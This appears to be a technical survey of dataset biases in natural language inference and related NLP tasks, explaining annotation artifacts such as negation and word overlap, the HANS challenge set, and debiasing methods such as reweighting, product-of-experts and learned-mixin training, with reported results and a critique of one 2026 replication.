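# Known and unknown dataset biases in NLP: filtering data and changing the training objective

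## What a dataset bias is, and what it means to specify one in advance

In natural language processing (NLP), a dataset bias is a pattern that predicts the right label in one dataset but may not do so in others. Researchers also call it a shortcut or a spurious correlation. A text classifier learns to assign each text one label from a fixed list by training on many thousands of labelled examples. Ordinary training does not separate the patterns that belong to the task from those that come from how people built the dataset. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score well on test data from the same source but fail on text from elsewhere.

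Developers can counter this in two main ways. They can filter the training data to remove examples that a shortcut would solve on its own, or they can change the training objective, the quantity that training optimises, so that the model gains little from learning the shortcut. Developers can use either method with or without first describing a particular bias.

### The task and its two standard biases

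Much of the research on these tools uses one task, natural language inference (NLI). The input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier labels the pair "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if it makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the first very large dataset for the task, the Stanford corpus SNLI, which has 570,152 pairs. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".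 Four more workers then labelled about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five annotators agreed on 98% of these, so the labels are mostly sound. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used nearly the same procedure for MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the rest. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still uses both corpora to evaluate large language models.

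People paid to write hypotheses for one premise after another fall into habits. Negating something is often the quickest way to write a false sentence. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", SNLI has the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong indicators of contradiction. *DBR* (2025), a paper on a more recent training method, still uses negation words as its example of a shortcut.

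To measure how much such habits reveal about the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 67% of the SNLI test set and about 53% of the MNLI test set, while always guessing the most common label gives about 35%. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, which the classifier never receives, so most of its advantage over guessing has to come from the way workers wrote the hypotheses. The problem extends beyond these two corpora. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that a hypothesis-only model clearly beat guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

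Negation accounts for only part of the bias. In MNLI, each of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction appears in no more than 7.6% of that label's training examples. Workers also added purpose clauses to make neutral hypotheses, replaced "dog" with "animal" to make entailed ones, and made neutral hypotheses longer than entailed ones. A developer listing the biases in SNLI will have a long list and no obvious way to tell when it is complete.

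The shortcut fails on a pair such as "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats", an illustration from *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019). The two statements are compatible, but a model that relies on the negation will predict contradiction. This is a bias-conflicting example, meaning that the biased feature points to the wrong label. The bamboo-sticks pair is a biased example, because the word "not" is enough to get the label right.

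Word overlap, the other standard bias, involves both sentences. If every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label in MNLI is usually entailment. "The judge was paid by the actor" does entail "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge", which uses the same words, does not. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs in MNLI that follow the rule and 261 that break it. A model may learn little about word order even from those 261, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), and the model could fit these by learning another shortcut about negation.

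### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test set to check whether models had learned the overlap rule. It covers the general rule and two narrower versions of it. Under the "subsequence" version, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, which wrongly allows the inference from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced". Under the "constituent" version, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

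For each version of the rule, the researchers wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns that are all plausible subjects or objects for the verbs, so that a model cannot succeed by rejecting absurd sentences. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these pairs. A prediction of neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment.

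They then tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was state of the art at the time. All four nearly always answered "entailment". On examples where that answer was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing, although BERT scored about 84% on MNLI's own test set. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, and linguists scored 97%. The crowd workers erred about equally often on both labels, so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain why the models' errors fell mostly on one label.

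Half the examples in HANS are labeled "entailment", so a model that always follows the overlap rule scores 50% overall. An overall score in the sixties can therefore mean that a model gets a fair number of the hard cases right. HANS tests only for overlap, so a model could do well on it and still treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

### A definition

What makes negation a bias, when it is also a perfectly good part of English? He and colleagues answer with a comparison of two distributions: *P*, which produced the training data, and *Q*, which produces the data that the model meets in use. They split an input *x* into two parts, *b(x)* and *g(x)*, and assume that the parts are independent of each other once the label *y* is given. The part *g(x)*, roughly the meaning of the two sentences, relates to the label in the same way everywhere:

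p(g(x) | y) = q(g(x) | y)

The part *b(x)*, say the presence of "not", may be exactly as common in use as in training, but what it indicates about the label changes:

p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x))

A dataset bias is a feature of this second sort. Negation is one if, as *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports, it is correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. The independence assumption is a simplification. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) use a similar assumption in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* and concede that it will often be too strong.

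Under this definition, the bias is in the relation between a feature and the label. Deleting the feature is not a solution, because removing a word such as "not" changes the meaning of the sentence. The definition also refers to *Q*, which the developer does not observe during training. He and colleagues argue that good performance on *Q* is impossible without further information. The developer must therefore make an assumption that does not come from the data, either about which features are unreliable or about what unreliable features tend to look like.

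*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a definition that does not use *Q*, on which a single feature is spurious unless all labels are equally likely given that feature. Anyone can check this on the training data. However, the definition treats every correlation between a single feature and a label the same way, and the paper points out that, intuitively, such correlations differ. For example, a word may correlate with a label because workers were in a hurry, or because of what the word means.

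### Artefacts and social patterns

In NLP, "bias" also commonly means the unequal treatment of groups of people, a meaning that partly overlaps with the one used here. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, complain that the word's meaning varies from paper to paper, and they sort biases by origin. One category is label bias, where the labels in the source data diverge from an ideal distribution with respect to some human attribute, for instance because annotators hold stereotypes. Later work on NLI borrowed this term, but it fits only loosely, since the label on an example like SNLI's bamboo-sticks pair is correct. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artefacts don't make any particular example wrong, but they skew the sample towards certain kinds of contradiction or entailment.

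Toxic language detection is the task of flagging hateful or abusive posts. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the artefacts of NLI datasets with biases in this task that rest on social dynamics. Its main example is dialect. Detectors associate markers of African American English with toxicity and flag inoffensive greetings that contain them. The label on such a post may itself be wrong, because an annotator unfamiliar with the dialect mistook a friendly post for a hostile one.

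This case fits the definition by *P* and *Q* poorly, because if the same sort of annotator labels the test data, dialect will predict "toxic" there too and no shift will appear. The labels have to be compared with those the posts ought to have, which is why Shah and colleagues refer to an ideal distribution. Researchers must choose and defend that distribution. Both cases count as dataset bias in the broad sense of a pattern that need not hold elsewhere, but a method that assumes the labels are correct and treats only the features as unreliable is better suited to the artefacts.

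### When a bias counts as known

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) counts a bias as unknown when the available description of its features is too imprecise for existing methods to identify the examples that may be biased. A developer may therefore be quite sure that a dataset has a bias that is still unknown in this sense. A bias is pre-specified if a description precise enough to identify these examples is available before training begins, and unspecified if a method has to weaken the bias without one.

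Word overlap is easy to specify in advance, since a few lines of code can compute the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. Negation is easy too. One of the detectors that He and colleagues built checks for "not" and "n't", along with overlap and the difference in length. Clark and colleagues allow any predictor that captures the shortcut, not just a list of words, and for one question-answering dataset they used a tagger that finds names. Each of these approaches produces a bias-only model, which predicts the label from the suspect features alone.

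Some descriptions are much broader. He and colleagues also trained a classifier on the hypothesis alone, without specifying any words. It can pick up negation, purpose clauses and sentence length together, plus annotation habits that nobody has listed. This still counts as specifying a bias under Utama and colleagues' criterion, because the classifier identifies biased examples. However, He and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier that does well on partial input is not always exploiting a bias, since that input can carry legitimate information about the label. If a developer merely suspects that the annotators' style gives the label away, the bias is still unknown, even if the suspicion is well founded.

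### Two tools, with and without a named bias

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a taxonomy of the field, places detection before mitigation because researchers must know about a shortcut before they can mitigate it. Methods for unspecified biases relax that order by looking for suspicious examples instead of a suspicious feature. One such method is AFLite, which removes examples that simple classifiers find too predictable. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) presents AFLite and contrasts it with earlier methods that target only known NLI biases. Zhou and colleagues compare the two approaches for toxicity, likewise using a training objective for pre-defined biases and filtering for unspecified ones.

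The pairing is a habit of the literature, and nothing in the tools requires it.

| | Filter the data | Change the training objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Bias named in advance** | Remove the examples that a bias-only model labels correctly and train on the rest (a baseline in He and colleagues) | Train the main model together with a bias-only model, then use the main model alone (Clark and colleagues) |
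| **Bias not named** | Remove the examples that simple classifiers find easy (AFLite, in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*) | Let a briefly trained weak learner stand in for the bias-only model (Utama and colleagues) |

Some methods only partly specify the bias in advance. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) uses a statistical test to find the features tied to each label, and a filter to reject examples that contain them. The developer chooses which family of features to examine, and the test is used to identify the biased ones.

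### What to measure

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data, with the same biases. Shortcuts raise this accuracy, so a model that stops using one may score lower without having become worse at the task. A challenge set, such as HANS, contains examples on which a given shortcut leads to wrong answers. Researchers have to describe a bias before they can build a challenge set for it, which limits the evidence on unknown biases. Utama and colleagues acknowledge that they only simulate not knowing the bias. They withhold its description from the method and then test on sets such as HANS, which exist because researchers had already found the bias.

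Neither measure directly shows what a method has discarded or what it has overlooked. "Coverage" can refer to either of these. Example coverage is how much of the training data, and of the phenomena in it, the main model still learns from. An SNLI pair with "dog" in the premise and "animal" in the hypothesis may be easy to label from the hypothesis alone, but it also shows that dogs are animals. Gururangan and colleagues warn that a model trained without such pairs may not learn relations of this kind. Down-weighting an example also reduces example coverage, though less sharply than deleting it.

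Bias coverage is the number of biases in a dataset that a method weakens. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, distinguish the bias that a method targets from hidden biases in the same data, and note that it is hard to list every bias in a dataset. Filtering can also add biases. Gururangan and colleagues observe that if a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word survives mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, so its presence becomes evidence against contradiction.

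## Training objectives against a bias named in advance

A developer who can describe a bias can choose a training objective that reduces a model's reliance on it. In the two-stage procedure that Clark and colleagues proposed, the developer first trains a bias-only model and freezes its parameters. The developer then trains the main model on the same examples in an ensemble with the bias-only model, so the loss depends on both models' predictions. If the bias-only model already supplies the shortcut, the main model can reduce the loss only slightly by learning it too. At test time the developer uses the main model alone.

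### Building the bias-only model

For the word-overlap bias, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features. Two record whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise and whether all its words appear in the premise. Another is the share of hypothesis words that appear in the premise. The remaining two measure how far words in one sentence are from their nearest counterparts in the other, using word vectors, which place words of similar meaning close together. They made the classifier give "neutral" and "contradiction" equal probability, so it could only separate entailment from the other two labels.

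A good bias-only model does well on the training distribution and badly on data where the bias fails. He and colleagues tested this with their classifier that uses overlap, negation and length features. It scored 65.4% on MNLI but got every non-entailed pair in HANS wrong. Their hypothesis-only classifier lost little accuracy on HANS because it has no access to overlap.

A bias-only model can also be too accurate. He et al. built one that uses the words of both sentences but not their order, and it scored 81.2% on SNLI. Words alone carry much of a sentence's meaning, so a main model trained against this classifier may discard useful information. Bias-only models are still in use and have stayed small. The one in *DBR*, for example, is a single-layer network trained for one pass over at most 3,000 examples.

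### Reweighting and the product of experts

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p_main(y), where p_main(y) is the probability that the main model gives to the true label *y*. Reweighting, the simplest correction, multiplies this loss by a weight for each example:

weight = 1 − p_bias(y)

If the bias-only model gives the true label a probability of 0.8, the example counts for a fifth of its normal weight.

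The product of experts instead changes the prediction on which the loss is computed. For each label *k*, it multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p_train(k) = p_bias(k) · p_main(k) / Σ_j p_bias(j) · p_main(j)

The loss is then −log p_train(y). Suppose the bias-only model gives the three labels probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the main model gives them (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The products are 0.4, 0.025 and 0.025, which rescale to about (0.89, 0.06, 0.06).

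| Loss on the example | First label is true | Second label is true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Reweighted | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| Product of experts | 0.12 | 2.89 |

Both methods almost remove the example's influence on training if the shortcut gives the right answer. On bias-conflicting examples, reweighting never raises the loss above its ordinary value. The product doubles it here, because the main model has to offset the shortcut's confident wrong prediction.

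The gradient, which determines how far each training step moves the model, shows the same pattern. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, work it out for a task with two labels. Let *m* be the main model's score for the true label and *w* the bias-only model's score, where a positive score favours the true label and zero means undecided. The gradient of the product loss with respect to *m* is

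sigmoid(m + w) − 1

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A negative gradient means that training raises *m*. Take a main model that is undecided, so *m* = 0:

- With *w* = 3, the bias-only model is confident and right, and the gradient is −0.05.
- With *w* = 0, the bias-only model is undecided, and the gradient is −0.50, exactly as in ordinary training.
- With *w* = −3, the bias-only model is confident and wrong, and the gradient is −0.95.

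In the last case, the product keeps training the main model long after it has the right answer. At *m* = 5, the product still gives a gradient of −0.12, whereas ordinary training would have almost stopped, with a gradient of −0.007.

When the bias-only model is certain of the correct answer, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. Clark and colleagues consider this a weakness because it shrinks the effective training set. They would prefer a method that made the main model solve such examples without relying on the bias, but they suspect that this would require controlling how the model reaches each answer.

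### Why multiply?

The product follows from the assumption in the definition of a dataset bias, that the biased part of the input, *b(x)*, and the rest, *g(x)*, are independent given the label. The derivation by Clark and colleagues applies Bayes' rule twice:

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | g(x)) · p(b(x) | y, g(x))

= p(y | g(x)) · p(b(x) | y)

∝ p(y | g(x)) · p(y | b(x)) / p(y)

The second line uses the independence assumption. In the last line, a bias-only model estimates p(y | b(x)), and the developer wants p(y | g(x)), the prediction from everything except the bias. A model usually can't be trained on g(x) directly, because there is no way to write out a sentence pair with the bias removed. The main model therefore receives the whole input, and training the product to match p(y | x) encourages the main model to estimate p(y | g(x)). The factor p(y) can be dropped when the labels are about equally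 common, as they are in MNLI.

He et al. independently arrived at the same objective through residual fitting. They add the raw scores of the bias-only and main classifiers, and train the main one to correct the bias-only one's errors. Adding scores before converting them to probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities and renormalising. Their analysis splits the objective into the ordinary one and an extra term, −log Σ_k p_bias(k) · p_main(k), which training pushes upward. The sum inside the logarithm measures how much the two models agree. It is 0.45 in the worked example, and would rise to 0.8 if the main model put all its probability on the label that the bias favours. The objective penalises agreement with the bias-only model, but a higher probability on the true label can offset the penalty.

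### Learning how much to trust the bias

The independence assumption often fails. The main model receives the whole input, so it may be able to detect when the bias-only model is unreliable. In that case, it can lower the loss by adjusting its output to cancel the bias-only model's errors, and those adjustments remain after the developer removes the bias-only model.

Clark and colleagues' remedy, the learned-mixin, gives the main model a separate way to express this knowledge. It raises the bias-only probabilities to a power *t(x)* that depends on the example:

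p_train(k) ∝ p_main(k) · p_bias(k)^t(x)

The main model computes *t(x)* from its last hidden layer, using a softplus function, log(1 + e^z), to keep it positive. A value of 1 gives the plain product. A value of 0 turns bias-only probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) into equal ones, so the bias-only model has no effect, and a value of 2 sharpens them to about (0.97, 0.015, 0.015).

This freedom lets the main model learn the bias itself and set *t(x)* to zero everywhere, which is ordinary training again. A second version therefore adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the entropy of the adjusted bias-only distribution. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. In the example, entropy falls from 1.10 when *t(x)* is 0 to 0.64 when *t(x)* is 1 and 0.16 when *t(x)* is 2, so the penalty pushes training towards using the bias-only model. The developer has to choose the strength of the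 penalty, and Clark and colleagues chose it using the test sets.

### Artificial biases that separate the methods

Clark and colleagues added three biases to MNLI to compare the methods under controlled conditions. Each bias is an extra token at the start of the hypothesis, and the bias-only model sees only that token. The token is random in the test set.

- **Indicator:** the token names the true label 80% of the time.
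- **Excluder:** the token names the true label only 3% of the time, so it nearly always rules one label out.
- **Dependent:** a second token at the end of the hypothesis shows whether the first can be trusted. In 80% of examples the first token is right nine times out of ten, and in the rest it is random.

| Training objective | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
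| Reweighting | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 76.8% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, on data with random tokens | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

Reweighting does little about the Excluder bias. After ruling out one label, the bias-only model splits its probability between the other two, so the true label gets about 0.5 in almost every example and the weights are nearly equal. The product of experts uses the bias-only model's whole distribution, including the near-zero probability on the excluded label.

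The product handles the Dependent bias poorly. The bias-only model has no access to the final token, so it relies on the first token equally in every example. The main model receives both tokens and learns to subtract the bias-only model's prediction where the first token is random. When tested alone on such examples, the main model gave the label named by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it a third, so it had learned the bias in reverse. The learned-mixin gave 34.5%. As intended, it had set *t(x)* to practically zero where the first token was random and to about 1.9 elsewhere.

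He and colleagues planted a similar bias in SNLI by putting the name of a label in front of the hypothesis, but pretended to know only that the bias was somewhere in the hypothesis. When the planted label was correct in 90% of training examples, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy and residual fitting lost at most about 5. If the planted label is correct in every example, neither method can work. The bias-only model is then always right, so the main model receives no gradient, and only new data would help.

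### Results on HANS

HANS exposes a real bias, and no one knows exactly how it relates to the rest of the input. The table gives Clark and colleagues' results for BERT trained on MNLI against their overlap classifier, averaged over eight runs. The last two columns are averages over the three versions of the overlap rule.

| Training objective | MNLI | HANS, all | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, non-entailed pairs |
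|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 62.4% | 98.4% | 26.4% |
| Reweighting | 83.5% | 69.2% | 77.7% | 60.6% |
| Product of experts | 83.0% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 71.2% |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3% | 64.0% | 98.1% | 29.9% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 84.0% | 66.2% | 96.1% | 36.2% |

Reweighting raises accuracy on HANS by 6.8 points and the product raises it by 5.5, while both lose about one point on MNLI. Ordinary BERT answered "entailment" on about 86% of HANS pairs, against 47% for the product-trained model. That model's accuracy fell by a third on the easy half of HANS, where "entailment" is correct, and rose by 45 points on the hard half, where it is wrong. Answering "entailment" less often at random would not have improved the overall score, so some of the gain must come from telling the pairs apart better. The product-trained model's overall score of 68% is still far below the 97% that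 linguists score.

The methods ranked differently on HANS than on the artificial biases. With BERT, reweighting, the crudest method, did best, and the learned-mixin hardly changed the model. Clark and colleagues noticed that scores varied widely between runs and speculated that the ensembles add to this instability. For a recurrent network that lacked BERT-style pretraining, HANS accuracy started at 50.6%, and no method raised it above 54%.

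### Results on question answering

The learned-mixin does much better on questions about images. The VQA-CP dataset splits its questions so that the typical answers differ between training and test. For example, the most common answer to questions beginning "What sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The bias-only model takes only the question's type, one of 65, as input. Ordinary training scored 39.2%, and reweighting and the product were both within a percentage point of that. The learned-mixin reached 48.7%, or 52.1% with the penalty.

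One likely reason is that a question's type predicts some answers better than others, and the main model can detect which. The learned *t(x)* had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the expected accuracy of the bias-only model. It was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the typical answer "no" is likely to be right, and zero for "Is this a photo or painting?", which belongs to the same question type but can't be answered with "no".

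Adversarial SQuAD tests reading comprehension with passages that each contain an added distractor sentence closely resembling the question. The bias-only model picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question, giving rare words more weight. Results are measured by F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. On the version with the strongest distractors, ordinary training scored 42.5, the product 44.4, and the learned-mixin with penalty 48.3. Without the penalty, the learned-mixin did no better than ordinary training.

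Those scores rose to 47.2 and 51.8 when the researchers made the bias-only model ignore pronouns and numbers. They did this because the distractors never repeat a pronoun or number from the question. The extra gain therefore depends on knowing how the test was built, not just on knowing that models match words. With this change, the score on ordinary SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 78.6 with the product and to 75.9 with the penalised learned-mixin.

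Clark and colleagues conclude that the learned-mixin, with a suitable entropy penalty, almost always outperforms the product of experts. This holds for question answering but not for BERT on HANS. Zhou and colleagues later applied the learned-mixin to toxic language data.

### Discounting examples or deleting them

Deleting the examples that a bias-only model labels correctly is equivalent to product-of-experts training in the special case where the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1 on those examples and gives all labels equal probability on the rest. The biased examples then contribute no gradient, and the others contribute their ordinary gradient. In He and colleagues' experiment with planted labels, deletion guided by a perfect detector of the planted label did better than both ordinary training and residual fitting with the less precise hypothesis-only model.

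Real bias-only models are never that precise, so deletion does great damage. He and colleagues used a classifier based on overlap, negation and length features for both residual fitting and deletion. Residual fitting lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 81.7%, and deletion lowered it to 51.7%. On HANS, the BERT trained on the remaining examples answered "non-entailment" almost every time. Those examples are the ones the classifier gets wrong, so high overlap tends to go with non-entailment in them, and the model learns this reversed rule. Gururangan and colleagues had predicted the same effect for the word "no".

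The main model's capacity matters too. BERT lost 2.4 points on MNLI when trained against the bias-only model that sees all the words without their order. An older model that compares words but ignores their order fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, presumably because the objective discouraged nearly everything it could learn.

Negation bias was harder to reduce than overlap bias. He and colleagues also used a stress test that appends phrases such as "false is not true" to sentences. After ordinary training, BERT's F1 score on the test's entailed pairs, which combines how many it finds with how often it is right when it predicts entailment, was 2.4. The score rose only to 4.3 with the classifier that had an explicit negation feature, and the highest score was 17.9. They note that the odd added phrases may disturb models in other ways, so the test does not isolate negation.

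### Joint training and several biases at once

A developer can also train both models at the same time, which saves a training stage. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) attach the bias-only model to the main model as a branch and prevent the branch's own loss from changing any parameters the two models share. Their product of experts gained 4.4 points on HANS, close to the gain Clark and colleagues report.

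They also generalise reweighting. Their debiased focal loss multiplies the ordinary loss by

(1 − p_bias(y))^γ

where a larger γ discounts biased examples more steeply. Clark and colleagues' reweighting is the case γ = 1. With the default of γ = 2, an example whose true label the bias-only model rates at 0.8 keeps 4% of its weight instead of 20%. This loss raised HANS accuracy from 61.9% to 69.3%, again ahead of the product.

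Which method works best against hypothesis-only bias depends on the dataset and the model. The usual test is SNLI-hard, the part of the SNLI test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. BERT's accuracy there rose from 80.5% to 83.0% with the focal loss and to 82.2% with the product, while its accuracy on the full test set fell by one point or less. With InferSent, an older and weaker model, the product did slightly better than the focal loss on SNLI-hard (73.7% against 73.1%), and the focal loss lowered accuracy on the full test set by almost 11 points. The largest gain came on FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence. The product raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3% on a version balanced so that the claim alone doesn't help predict the label, without lowering accuracy on the ordinary development set.

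In these experiments, training against one bias also did little to protect against another. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI against hypothesis-only bias, its HANS score dropped from 61.9% to 60.4%. Training against overlap barely helped on the hard part of MNLI. To cover both biases, they multiplied the main model's predictions by those of two bias-only models, which raised the HANS score to 68.0% and accuracy on the hard part of MNLI from 77.6% to 78.6%. A developer can therefore target more biases, but each one needs its own bias-only model.

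Results from He and colleagues partly conflict with this. Their BERT improved a lot on HANS when trained against a hypothesis-only model. On the plain overlap version of the rule, it improved even more than when trained against the overlap classifier. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. HANS scores vary so much between runs that a large gain against a bias the bias-only model cannot capture deserves some suspicion.

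### Removing the information instead

All these methods leave the biased features available to the main model and change only how much using them reduces its training loss. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the biased information from the model's representation of the hypothesis. They used InferSent, which encodes the premise and the hypothesis as separate vectors, and added a classifier, the adversary, that learns to predict the label from the hypothesis vector alone. The encoder receives the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed, so it learns to produce hypothesis vectors that make the label harder for the adversary to predict.

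The adversary failed, but the encoder's hypothesis vectors still contained information about the label. A new classifier trained on those vectors, with the encoder frozen, did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on SNLI-hard from 68.0% to 66.3%. A second version paired some hypotheses with random premises and penalised correct answers on those pairs. It removed more of the bias, but accuracy fell to 78.3% on the full test set and 55.6% on SNLI-hard.

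Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues suggest that the task needs some of the hypothesis features behind the bias. The adversarial approach also applies only to biases that a model can learn from one part of the input alone, which excludes word overlap. Researchers have continued to refine the approach. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020), for example, uses several adversaries at once.

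*A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov, 2021) guarantees that the hypothesis alone has no influence by training a model to generate the premise from the hypothesis and a label. To classify a pair, the model checks which label makes the actual premise most probable, treating all labels as equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the hypothesis alone then can't favour any label. The best such model scored 70.8% on the SNLI test set and 73.2% on SNLI-hard, whose examples were chosen to defeat the bias, so the usual drop on hard examples disappeared. However, the same pretrained model with ordinary training scored higher on both, at 90.8% and 81.0%. Generating a whole premise is much harder than choosing between three labels.

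Asael and colleagues measure remaining bias by the drop in score from the full test set to the hard one. For BERT on SNLI, the drop is about 10 points after ordinary training and 6.6 after training with the focal loss, so by this measure the focal loss removes roughly a third of the bias. The hard examples may also be harder for reasons other than bias, but the generative model's similar scores on the two sets suggest that this explains only a small part of the drop.

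### A replication on SNLI in 2026

In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trained ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained model, on SNLI. Accuracy was 89.3% with standard training and 89.1% with debiasing. Debiasing reduced bias agreement, the share of test examples on which the main model and a hypothesis-only model choose the same label, from 49.85% to 45.00%.

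The paper divides each example's loss by the hypothesis-only model's highest probability raised to the power of 1.5. This is a form of reweighting, not the product of experts named in the paper's title. Unlike Clark and colleagues' version, it ignores whether the confident prediction is correct. It therefore also reduces the weight of examples on which the shortcut is confidently wrong, whereas a product of experts emphasises those examples most. The reported weights don't fit the formula. An example with a confidence of 0.38 should count 3.7 times as much as one with 0.91, but Mathew lists weights of 2.74 and 0.27, a ratio of about ten. The abstract says that an ablation, a comparison of different settings, identified 1.5 as the best power, but the figure caption describes that ablation as simulated.

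The hypothesis-only model is surprisingly weak. Mathew's results table gives its accuracy as 45.8%, while others get far more out of SNLI hypotheses:

| Source | Hypothesis-only model | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Mathew | ELECTRA-small | 45.8% |
| He and colleagues | BERT | 61.8% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | simple text classifier | 67% |
| Asael and colleagues | BERT | 70.8% |

*Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) reports 71.9% with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports 72% with BERT on a filtered version of the dataset. Mathew's abstract gives 57.7%, but the model used for the agreement scores can't have had that accuracy. Two models that are right on 57.7% and 89.1% of the same examples must both be right on at least 46.8% of them, and the reported agreement is lower.

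The hypothesis-only model's weakness also limits what the drop in agreement shows. A perfect classifier would agree with this model exactly as often as the model is right, which is 45.8% of the time. Agreement under standard training was only four points higher, and debiasing removed that excess. But a hypothesis-only model that misses most of the known bias can't train the main model to avoid that bias or reveal whether the main model still uses it. SNLI-hard would have been a better check, but Mathew does not report a result on it. The nearest equivalent is a set of 150 SNLI test pairs with negation and high word overlap, on which accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs.

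## Training objectives that let a weak model find the bias

The bias-only models described so far all start from a description of the bias, such as a list of overlap features. But the product of experts only needs a second set of probabilities that are confident where a shortcut works. In 2020, two groups independently took these probabilities from a weak learner, a small or briefly trained model that is given the whole input but no information about the bias.

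This approach assumes that biases are simple enough for the weak learner to find, and that the task is hard enough that the learner finds little else. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, admit that nothing guarantees biases will be simple, but they expect complex ones to do less harm because models are less prone to fit them. They also note that some simple patterns are legitimate. For example, in visual question answering, a question beginning "How many" calls for a number, whatever the picture shows.

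### Two ways to build a weak learner

Utama and colleagues train a copy of the main model, BERT, on a small random sample for several epochs, or passes over the data. They used 2,000 examples and three epochs for MNLI, and 500 examples and four epochs for QQP, a dataset of question pairs labelled as duplicates or not. This weak model then predicts labels for the training examples it has not seen, and its predictions replace those of a bias-only model.

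The repeated passes make the weak learner confident. After one pass over 5,000 examples, BERT already followed a bias the researchers had planted in the data, but gave most of its predicted labels a probability of only about 0.4. Reweighting by 1 − p_bias(y) would leave an example 60% of its weight at a probability of 0.4, but 5% at 0.95. Utama and colleagues therefore look for a sample size and number of epochs that give 60–70% accuracy on unseen training examples, with more than 90% of predictions above a confidence of 0.9. They can check both conditions on the training data.

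Sanh and colleagues limit the weak learner's size instead of its training data. They fine-tune TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, on the whole training set. It reaches 67% on MNLI, compared with 84% for the main BERT model, which has 110 million parameters.

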